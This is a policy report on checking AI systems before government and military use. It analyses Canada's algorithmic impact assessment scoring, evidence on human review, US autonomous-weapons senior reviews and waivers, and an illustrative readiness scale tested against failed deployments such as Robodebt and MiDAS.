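The risk points make up the raw score. If the project earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 of the 77), the tool deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. It then expresses the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

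The deduction can change a project's level. A project with a raw score of 95 (56 per cent) and 61 mitigation points would be at Level III. One more mitigation point would reduce its score to 80.75 (48 per cent) and move it to Level II.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the project gets no credit for a safeguard nobody can confirm. But for risk questions, it means a team that has not investigated a risk can get a lower impact level than a team that has.

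### What each level requires

The table summarises the requirements in the 2023 text, which governed the published assessments discussed below. A deputy head is the most senior official in a department.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One qualified expert | One qualified expert | Two qualified experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
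| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for refusals and regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

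At every impact level, departments must test for bias, monitor results, tell people how to challenge a decision, and consult their lawyers from the concept stage. According to the secretariat's guidance, this consultation can confirm whether the programme has the legal authority to proceed. Robodebt's planners received such advice and went ahead anyway, so the duty to consult would be stronger if someone outside the department had to see the advice.

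Before the 2025 amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to fill several of the gaps at the lower levels. Every system would need a public notice, training for its users and approval from at least an assistant deputy minister, the senior official responsible for the programme. Staff would have to be able to override decisions even at Level I. Departments would have to record complaints and overrides and use them to correct problems. The proposal treated a system as in production once it affected real clients, even during a beta test, which would leave little room for a pilot exemption like the one US agencies can use.

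### One assessment, from answers to duties

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that runs federal pay, has a large backlog of cases caused by its Phoenix pay system. It designed an AI assistant to look up the relevant rules and recommend steps to its compensation agents, who would still decide each case. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes a prototype running on synthetic data and shows the points for each answer. These are some of them:

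| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The project faces intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation | 3 |
| The clients are particularly vulnerable | 3 |
| The project needs new policy authority | 2 |
| The system's assessments require judgement or discretion | 4 |
| The effects of a decision are likely to be reversible | 2 |
| Little or no impact on rights or freedoms | 1 |
| Moderate impact on health and well-being | 2 |
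| Little or no impact on economic interests | 1 |
| The system uses personal information | 4 |
| It combines data from several sources | 4 |
| It connects to other IT systems | 4 |

The project's answers together gave a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37. The department used an older version of the tool, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set maximums of 126 for the raw score and 46 for mitigation. The deduction therefore required 36.8 mitigation points, which the project exceeded by 0.2. The deduction lowered the project's score to 45.9, which the tool rounded to 46. That is 37 per cent of 126, or Level II. Without the deduction, the score would have been 43 per cent, which is still Level II.

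At that level, the department had to either consult one expert and publish the review or a summary of it, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It also had to analyse the effects on different groups of people, post a notice, explain any refusal to the person concerned, and document the system for staff. The department planned to have a human make the decisions, although this was not required, and it did not need senior approval to launch the system.

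The answers show how much the score depends on the department's own view of its project. The department gave the lowest score for economic impact partly because the prototype used synthetic data, but bad advice on a real case could leave a public servant with the wrong salary. Connecting to other IT systems added as many points as the project's effects on rights, health and economic interests combined. The need for new policy authority added only 2 points out of a possible 126, although a project should not go ahead without that authority.

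The department later revised the assessment. Public Services and Procurement Canada reported a mitigation score of 38, and the project stayed at Level II.

A single point can matter more for projects nearer a boundary. A Government of Canada assessment of a proposed hiring pilot, in which AI would score candidates, shows a raw score of 33 and a mitigation score of 37. The mitigation deduction reduced the raw score to 28, which is at Level I. If the older maximum of 126 applied, the raw score was 26.2 per cent, which would have put the pilot at Level II without the deduction. In that case, one fewer mitigation point would have removed the deduction and added requirements for peer review and a public notice.

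*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes an employment insurance system that picks out claims officers don't need to recalculate because the result would not change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the system a score of 30 and places it at Level I. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, which is a useful safeguard. But the 2023 rules did not require the department to tell claimants about the system, so someone whose claim it had wrongly set aside might never think to ask.

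### Impact levels and readiness levels

An impact level describes how much harm a system could do, and therefore how much evidence a department should gather before using it. A readiness level describes how much of that evidence the department has already produced. Readiness should rise as a team tests the system and prepares its staff, but the impact level should stay the same unless the decision, the people affected or the data change. For example, a system that decides asylum claims could be at Level IV when it is first proposed, even though its readiness is close to zero.

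A government could use the impact level to set the minimum readiness for deployment. The benefits agency from the earlier examples rated its capacity to review flagged claims at 3 on its own nine-level scale. It might adopt these thresholds:

| Impact level | Minimum rating for review capacity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| I | 3 | A written estimate of the workload |
| II | 5 | A timed trial on past claims |
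| III | 7 | A pilot in which staff keep up with real claims |
| IV | 8 | The same, with results confirmed by someone outside the agency |

The agency could deploy a Level I system with its present staff, but if its fraud model were at Level III, it could only run a pilot. It would set similar thresholds for data and training, and require legal authority at every level. The comparison uses only the order of the ratings, so it avoids the arithmetic that Kujawski criticised in the System Readiness Level. It also keeps minor projects from needing heavy approvals like those that delayed the Australian complaints model.

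Because every threshold now depends on the impact level, a project's supporters have a strong reason to argue for a low one. US agencies did something similar when they reclassified systems as not high-impact. Canada's tool makes this easier because mitigation can reduce the score that determines the required safeguards. Good audit trails and wide consultation make a department readier, but a wrongful refusal would hurt the claimant just as much. The tool would be clearer if mitigation counted only towards readiness.

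Canada's requirements also describe actions more often than results. A department can hold the Level III training courses and assign someone to make each final decision without showing that this person notices the system's mistakes. To meet a readiness threshold, the department would have to provide that evidence.

### Coverage and effect

There is little public evidence on how often the directive changes a decision. Das and colleagues examined the federal AI Register, which the government launched in November 2025 with 409 systems from 42 organisations, though it has more than 200 departments and agencies. In 2019–20, the government counted over 300 AI projects across 80 per cent of federal institutions. The two counts may use different definitions of projects and institutions, but the gap in coverage suggests that the register is incomplete. The government calls the register an early version,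 assembled from existing records such as published assessments and answers to parliamentary questions.

The register also includes systems that the directive does not cover, since 86 per cent of the entries are for internal use and many make no decision about a client. It therefore cannot be used to count the departments that have skipped an assessment. Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff are trained to interpret results or recognise failures, even for systems used in medical or security decisions. The fields they describe include a system's status, developer and data sources, but not whether an assessment led anyone to change or stop the system.

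Officials have known about some of the problems for years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of published assessments and the peer review process as issues for consultation. A late assessment can't influence the decision to launch, although it can still inform the public. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, issued in January 2025, includes rules on reviewers' conflicts of interest. These rules should make the reviews more credible, but a reviewer has no power to stop a project.

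### Does human review work?

At Levels III and IV, the directive relies heavily on the person who makes the final decision. Other departments voluntarily give the assurance that a person will decide. Veterans Affairs Canada uses an AI tool to summarise the medical and service records in disability claims, and emphasises that employees review the information and decide every application. This protects a veteran only if the employee would notice anything the summary left out, which is hard to do without reading the records.

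The best-known case against relying on such review is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though people have seldom shown this ability. Reviewers often accept an algorithm's mistakes and can overrule its correct results. He also objected that requiring human review makes a faulty system look safe, so an agency can adopt it and later blame the employee who approved the result. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

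*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports his first point. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated by gender, and others used one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system. Public officials have different duties and might behave differently.

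Experiments with officials are less discouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made them more alert to it. These results are evidence that people don't trust algorithms more than human experts, but they don't show that officials can tell good advice from bad.

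The best reply to Green is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied real decisions at a US child-welfare hotline. A technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. The staff didn't know which scores were wrong, but they were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had other information about each family, which probably helped them notice when a score didn't fit. Reviewers who see only the system's output don't have that information.

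Human review also has purposes besides catching errors. An official can hear facts that were never in the data, use discretion that the law gives to a person, and answer for the decision in court. MiDAS accused people of fraud with no such official involved. Agencies can follow Green's argument and still keep these officials, but they must stop treating an official's presence as proof of safety.

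Together, the studies suggest that human review can work when staff have independent information, enough time and real authority to disagree. Each agency therefore has to test review under its own conditions. Recording overrides, as the Canadian government proposed in 2024, would help but would not be enough, because an override rate of 1 per cent could mean that the model is excellent or that reviewers approve its flags without reading them.

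The pay department's assessment reports that the assistant cut the time agents spent handling certain cases by an average of 22 per cent, and that agents can check its analysis for errors. A more useful figure, which such assessments usually omit, would be how many errors agents catch in that shorter time.

The benefits agency's model wrongly flags 380 claims a month. If the agency had enough staff to review every flag and they upheld 5 per cent of the wrong ones, 19 households a month would lose payments they were owed. If they upheld 40 per cent, 152 households would. In both cases, the agency would satisfy a rule that a human must make the final decision.

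The agency could measure this before launch by mixing 100 claims it knew were wrongly flagged into the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers cleared 80, the true rate would probably be between about 70 and 90 per cent. If that was too low, the agency could give them more time or have them read each claim before seeing the model's flag, then repeat the test.

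## Readiness criteria and senior reviews for military AI

A soldier supervising an armed drone may have only seconds to overrule it, so armed forces depend heavily on the checks they make before they deploy a system. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that the usual checks are too narrow for AI. Browne is a US Air Force test pilot who manages development programmes, and Bailey heads a department at the National Intelligence University.

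Their main complaint is about TRLs. A target-recognition model could reach TRL 7 after a successful field demonstration and still fail in fog, at dusk or against new camouflage. Mechanical parts tend to fail in ways that engineers can predict and repeat, so engineers learn more from one demonstration of a part than from one demonstration of a model. TRLs also leave out the quality of training data and how well operators understand the system.

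### Five criteria and an exception for urgent need

Browne and Bailey propose five criteria, each with its own minimum standard:

| Criterion | Question for the reviewers | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to the commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement? | Testers try to make it attack a protected site and fail |
| Justified confidence | Is it reliable enough for this mission? | Error rates in many conditions, including under deliberate attack |
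| Governance | Can the organisation control it throughout its life? | Named people monitor it, and the contract lets the military inspect and update it |
| Data readiness | Do the data match the conditions it will meet? | Winter images as well as summer ones |
| Human readiness | Are operators and commanders prepared? | The share of operators who have qualified, and their results in exercises |

Alignment, data readiness and most of justified confidence concern the model. Governance and human readiness concern the receiving institution, here a military unit and its headquarters. Each minimum is a blocking condition, but Browne and Bailey don't give numbers for the minimums, so each review team would have to set its own.

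They would also let commanders in urgent need deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion, provided the commanders know about the shortfall and act to reduce the risk. They say other shortfalls, such as those in alignment and confidence, should stop deployment until someone corrects them. They are more flexible about people, and would accept a minimum of trained key personnel and basic tactics before the first deployment, with further training during early use.

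This is practical, since crews can't train fully on a system that is still changing. But it makes the institution's readiness the condition most likely to be relaxed under pressure, and Browne and Bailey don't say who decides that a need is urgent or how long an exception lasts.

The paper reports no trial on a real system, and its examples are hypothetical. It argues that the framework is feasible because tools such as simulators and test suites already exist. It recommends that an independent team, rather than the developers, make the assessment.

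An older scale, the Human Readiness Levels, became a US national standard in 2021 (ANSI/HFES 400-2021). It runs from 1 to 9 alongside the TRLs and grades how ready a system is for its intended users, for example whether they can operate it in realistic conditions. Browne and Bailey use the same name for something broader that includes doctrine, training and commanders' trust. The difference matters at a gate because a drone could reach a high level under the standard after trials with representative users, even if the unit about to receive it had trained nobody.

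### Which weapons need senior approval

The United States already requires one class of military AI to pass a check that covers people as well as technology. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons with autonomous functions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

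Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which for most programmes begins after the preliminary design review. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. Fast-track programmes and prototypes need the same approval if troops will use them in operations.

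Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review, although they still need ordinary testing and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, by engaging objects such as incoming missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

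The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, not just on its technical abilities. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can apparently carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. If the military used it only that way, it could count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review. Officials must record why a weapon is exempt, but they don't have to publish the reason. A weapon's classification can therefore matter more than the review, as it can when civilian agencies reclassify high-impact systems.

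The distinction can also become unclear in combat. An operator may send a semi-autonomous weapon against a particular formation of tanks, but not against just any tank of a certain model. An example in Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched at a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If they then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator still selected those targets.

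Software that chooses targets for other weapons poses a larger problem because it may not count as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile that does the damage. It proposes extending the definition to software that can select targets and direct weapons without an operator. Otherwise, the Pentagon could examine every missile carefully without ever holding a senior review of the software that chooses their targets.

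### What the reviewers must verify

The officials have seven things to verify at each stage. The table groups them by subject:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over force | Demonstrations confirm this, with the actual controls, tactics and training |
| Limits | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
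| People who are not targets | The design and planned use take account of the risk to them | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design reduces the chance and consequences of failure | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in conditions and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess performance and show that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
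| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and use it |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | The planned use is consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

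A good benchmark score could satisfy only part of the second column. The review also makes legality a separate condition, unlike Australia's readiness checklist and the seven US civilian practices. But the lawyers work for the department, so this condition gives less protection than the outside advice recommended after Robodebt.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. NASA has a similar rule, but an enemy may deliberately change a weapon's environment.

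The weakest part is again the number of people. According to CSIS, a typical drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people per drone, while Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems under one operator. If one operator supervised ten drones and each proposed a target every five minutes, the operator would have to make a decision every 30 seconds on average. Even a highly trained operator could lack the time to check the targets.

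A strict reviewer would test operators at that pace before accepting that they could exercise judgement. But the directive sets no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government has deliberately kept the word "appropriate" flexible because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. This flexibility is reasonable for a general policy, but it means that the standard in practice depends on what three officials accept in each case.

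### Waivers and the missing record

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who conduct the two reviews can ask for a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers, whereas civilian agencies must renew theirs every year.

A waiver removes the senior review and its two lists of checks. The separate duties to test the weapon, train its operators and review its legality remain, but senior officials outside the programme no longer confirm that this work has been done properly. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole. Congress has since tightened it slightly. The defence act for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

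There is almost no public evidence of how the senior review works in practice. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations: either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or any that did had received a waiver. In 2023, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

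Public evidence therefore does not show whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Few reviews and no known refusals could mean that the review discourages bad proposals early, that developers design their weapons to avoid it, or that it approves every proposal it receives. Some members of Congress may know more, because the Pentagon must report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

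### More weapons and fewer testers

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also calls for a training curriculum and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for national security AI. An annual review could also improve the gate, since officials could add lessons from the field without waiting a decade.

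These plans need staff to carry them out. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that checks weapons independently of the programmes that build them. Under the 2023 directive, the office oversees standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes, judges whether their results are good enough, and sets rules for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its earlier size.

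The military services run most of the tests themselves, so testing can continue with fewer staff at headquarters, but fewer people will be there to challenge a service's conclusions about its own weapon. The headcount doesn't show how many of the remaining staff understand machine learning, which may matter more than the total.

Meanwhile, the workload is likely to grow. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops uncrewed systems, began in late 2025 with $225 million, according to CSIS. Its 2027 budget request was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Hegseth also plans a four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

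The command could make the military a better receiving institution. One of its early tasks is to direct the services on robotics careers, which should produce more people who know these systems well. But the other milestones Vincent lists concern guidance, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, and none concerns testing or weapons review.

The Pentagon is also removing a check that companies used to provide. It adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). There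 is a good democratic argument that elected governments should set these limits instead of companies, but without the companies' check, more depends on the government's own reviews.

Some senators want firmer rules. Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse how a new directive might affect the risk to US troops.

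### The case for speed

When a benefits agency delays an AI system, it usually keeps its old process a little longer, but an army that delays one in wartime gives the enemy time to improve. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and most depend on a radio link that jamming can cut. A drone that can finish its mission without the link will get through jamming that stops the others. An army that waits for complete evidence may have to face such weapons without any of its own.

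Some of the evidence also comes only from use. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers, and it grew as units asked for more. Russia also learns from every engagement, and CSIS argues that the United States cannot match that rate of learning "by deliberating". That argument doesn't depend on how far Russia has got with autonomy, which CSIS describes inconsistently. It writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone, and later that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

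Delay also puts lives at risk. In April 2026 the US military used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the two-person crew of a jet shot down over Iran. An uncrewed aircraft would have needed no rescue. The US government has argued that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less harm to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, a stop decision could leave soldiers using a worse one. The same concern applies to defence against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

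This is a strong argument against a gate that assumes stopping does no harm, but a weaker one against Directive 3000.09, which already exempts from senior review many weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. Seconds matter most in such attacks, and the targets of these defensive weapons are usually machines. The review mainly affects offensive weapons, where the military has more choice about when to start an attack.

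There is also little public evidence that the review has slowed anything. CSIS blames American delays mostly on grand concepts imposed from the top, rival systems in each service, and efforts to connect old equipment. Its recommendations include experimenting in training exercises, where operators can learn in conditions the United States controls, and systematically evaluating how autonomous systems behave and fail. Both would produce evidence that a senior review needs.

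Fielding AI hastily can also reduce the military's freedom to act. Gallego warned that an accident could lead other countries to restrict US access, bases or flights, and that an adversary might therefore try to trigger one in a hastily fielded system. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this danger, because the adversary would look for conditions the testers had left out.

The Pentagon could keep an urgent route and still limit the risk. A waiver could expire after 90 days, cover only units whose operators had already qualified, and require an independent tester to examine the first results from the field. Commanders would get the weapon quickly, and the three senior officials would have evidence from real operations when deciding whether other units should have it.

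## What a readiness scale would have decided in these cases

Most of the checks described so far let reviewers decide how much evidence is enough. A stricter scale would specify the evidence required for each step before a project begins.

The scale below is an illustration, and no agency has tested it. It starts from the stages that Legara and colleagues proposed and adds two. In one, the system runs on live cases, but staff make every decision without seeing its output. The other covers sustained use after the original project team has moved on. To enter a stage, a project needs the evidence in that row and all the rows above it.

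| Stage | Approvals | Staffing | Oversight | Data links | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testing | A named owner; a legal basis for using the records | Someone who knows the cases grades the results | Pass marks fixed before the test | Past cases that represent the people the system will serve | Money for the tests |
| 2. Operation without effect on decisions | Consent of the offices that hold the live records | A count of expected cases and available reviewers | Staff compare the output with their own decisions | Live records arrive complete and on time | An estimate of the cost of full use |
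| 3. Limited pilot | Outside legal advice; a named authority sets the sites, end date and stopping limits | Enough trained reviewers for every case in the pilot | A person who can halt the system, a route of appeal and a record of errors | Corrections reach every connected system | Money to run the pilot and repair mistakes |
| 4. Broader use | The same authority approves expansion on the pilot's results | Reviewers kept up during the pilot, and each new site has enough | Reviewers caught a set share of planted errors | Links work at each new site | A full year's budget |
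| 5. Sustained use | A date for the next review, and a list of changes that bring it forward | Cover for leave and resignations | Someone outside the project checks errors and appeals | The supplier gives notice of changes | A permanent budget for staff and maintenance |

Reviewers can use judgement on most of these items, but six are blocking conditions:

- From stage 1, the agency has a legal basis for using the data.
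- From stage 3, lawyers outside the project confirm that the agency has the power to act on the output.
- From stage 3, reviewers can handle every case the system sends them.
- From stage 3, people can appeal, and a named person can halt the system.
- From stage 3, staff can record errors in a place where somebody compares them.
- From stage 5, the permanent budget pays for reviewers as well as software.

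The benefits agency would have discovered its staffing problem at stage 2, before any household waited longer for a payment. It would have run the model on a month's 10,000 claims, counted 830 flags, and found that its caseworkers could review only 300. It could then have limited a pilot to about 3,600 claims a month and hired more caseworkers before stage 4.

### Seven systems at two gates

The middle columns of the next table compare a gate where officials see only an evaluation of the model with one where they also apply the illustrative scale.

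| System | Model evaluation alone | With the illustrative scale | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye screening | Proceed | Limited pilot, after tests of each clinic's lighting, connection and staffing | A supervised study, in which staff found these problems after opening |
| Robodebt | Stop, because averaged debts rarely matched those staff calculated | Stop before stage 3 for lack of legal authority | National launch |
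| MiDAS | Stop, if anyone had tested it on decided cases | Stop before stage 3 for lack of reviewers | Automatic fraud findings for almost two years |
| SIGLA (Philippines) | Small trial, because the photographs came from too few schools | Limited pilot | Ten schools, then a plan for 100 instead of a national launch |
| SABAY (Philippines) | Small trial until the team validates it | Limited pilot until each region has staff to receive flagged pupils | Tests in ten schools, with national use planned for 2027 |
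| Veterans Affairs chat tools | Unclear for clinical work | Stage 2 until staff can record and compare errors | Clinical use, with new safeguards due by April 2027 |
| Mobile Fortify | Unclear, because ICE had not finished testing | Stop before stage 3 for lack of an appeals process and a fail-safe | Use in the field from May 2025 |

A readiness scale and model evaluation would have led to the same decision more often than a supporter of readiness scales might expect. Either would have stopped Robodebt and MiDAS and kept the Philippine tools in a small number of schools. In Thailand, the scale would have been stricter than model evaluation, but Google and the health ministry chose a limited study without using a scale.

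Why a readiness scale would have stopped Mobile Fortify depends on whose tests count. According to DHS AI Explorer, ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models behind the app. ICE got access to them through Customs and Border Protection, which used the vendor NEC. A gate that required ICE's own test results would have held the app back because there were none. If officials had accepted good results from Customs and Border Protection, only the institutional conditions would have stopped it.

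The chat tools are the clearest case in which a readiness scale would have led to a different decision, although nobody knows how they would have done in a clinical evaluation. The VA Office of Inspector General cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 3.5 per cent of the relevant sentences were missing from the output. The researchers considered 17 per cent of those omissions major, which is about six for every 1,000 relevant sentences. An evaluator might accept that rate only if clinicians reliably noticed the gaps. The department also didn't test the prompts that clinicians wrote and shared, although the wording of a prompt affects how many errors a model makes.

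Under the scale, the lack of an error record would have blocked a pilot. The inspector general searched an incident system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and staff could not tell which records a chat tool had helped to write. The department's AI leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines, so they did not apply the safeguards they required for the AI scribe.

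### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The table is biased towards the scale because the scale's conditions come from the same cases, and it is easy to write conditions that would have stopped failures whose causes are already public. The condition on legal authority comes from Robodebt, the one on reviewers from MiDAS, and the one on error records from Veterans Affairs.

Officials could have found the problems with Robodebt and the chat tools in advance, but a reviewer probably couldn't have predicted SIGLA's months of delay, so hindsight matters more in that case.

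The choice of cases is a harder problem, because investigators and journalists write about systems that harm people or stall, and seldom about one that works well in an office with too few reviewers and no appeals process. Suppose 10 of 100 systems fail, and a scale would have stopped all 10. It would look perfect to someone who studied only the failures. But if it would also have stopped 60 of the 90 successful systems, only one in seven of its stops would have been right. None of the cases here shows how many successful systems a scale would have stopped.

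### When a review pays for itself

In an invented example, 100 systems have passed model evaluation, but 30 of them are going to institutions that are not ready. Reviewing a system counts as a loss of 1 unit, a bad deployment as 10, and wrongly delaying a ready system as 2. Both reviews below wrongly stop 10 per cent of the 70 ready systems, but one catches 80 per cent of the unready ones and the other catches only 20 per cent.

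| | Catches 80% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Unready systems stopped | 24 | 6 |
| Losses avoided | 240 | 60 |
| Cost of 7 wrongful delays | −14 | −14 |
| Cost of 100 reviews | −100 | −100 |
| **Net gain** | **126** | **−54** |

If c is the share of unready systems that the review catches, the net gain is 300c − 114. The review breaks even when it catches 38 per cent of them. Below that, it is worse than no review, because the agency pays for all 100 reviews and still suffers most of the bad deployments.

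The answer also depends on what the systems do. If a bad deployment causes a loss of only 3 units, as it might for a tool that sorts internal mail, even the better review results in a net loss of 42 units. An agency should therefore reserve full reviews for systems that can do serious harm, much as Canada's directive sets stricter requirements for higher-impact decisions. With the original values, the better review also results in a net loss if fewer than about 15 in 100 systems are intended for unready institutions.

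The calculation favors reviews because it assumes that every unready deployment turns out badly and that stopping one has no downside. If each of those 24 correct stops also meant losing 2 units of benefits, the gain would fall from 126 to 78.

### Delay denies benefits

The European Union's rules for medical devices are good evidence that reviews can keep useful products from patients. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) describes manufacturers that cancelled or postponed launches and withdrew products, especially those for rare conditions. Some considered leaving the European market. Manufacturers have an interest in lighter rules, and Cobbaert works for one, Philips. But the European Commission's own evaluation concluded that these problems limit patients' access to new technology.

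Much of that burden comes from heavy documentation, overlapping laws and slow outside reviewers. The illustrative scale could easily create similar delays if an agency demanded a long report for every cell in the table. But unlike a single yes-or-no approval, the scale lets an agency begin stage 2 early and leave the existing service in place. A pilot then brings some of the benefit while the agency is still collecting evidence.

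A wrongful delay would have to do 20 units of harm, twice as much as a bad deployment, to cancel the whole gain from the better review in the calculation. Delay could be that harmful where the existing service is very poor. Thai patients, for example, sometimes waited ten weeks for their eye photographs to be read. In such a case, the agency could give its reviewers 30 days, after which a small pilot could begin if it met the blocking conditions.

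### Levels invite box-ticking

Officials who need a readiness level to proceed have a reason to complete the form but little reason to investigate further. In FedScoop's report on Homeland Security's late inventory, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against a "box-checking exercise just to make OMB happy". The forms also did not reliably show what agents were using. The public inventory was wrong for about a year about ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews, which it listed as not yet deployed until an updated entry gave June 2025 as the start date.

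A form can mislead even when every answer on it is true. If an official had asked whether the Veterans Health Administration had a system for reporting patient safety incidents, the correct answer would have been yes. The inspector general learned much more by searching that system for reports about AI.

Agencies can make box-ticking harder by asking for results, such as the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch, instead of training certificates. Someone outside the project would need to plant the errors and count how many are caught, since the project team wants to pass.

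The list of blocking conditions also has to stay short. *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on more than 1,200 resources and matches recommended steps to phases of adoption and to the teams likely to carry them out. This helps with planning, but an agency that made every recommendation a condition would produce a long file that few people read. Six blocking conditions are probably close to the most that a senior official can examine properly.

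### Staged reviews suit hardware better

NASA places its gates before expensive steps because engineers can't bring a spacecraft back to replace a part. A software team can release a small change and reverse it the same day, and it may learn more from a week of real use than from a month of paperwork. Manual approval of every change can stall a project, as it did with the complaints model in Australia.

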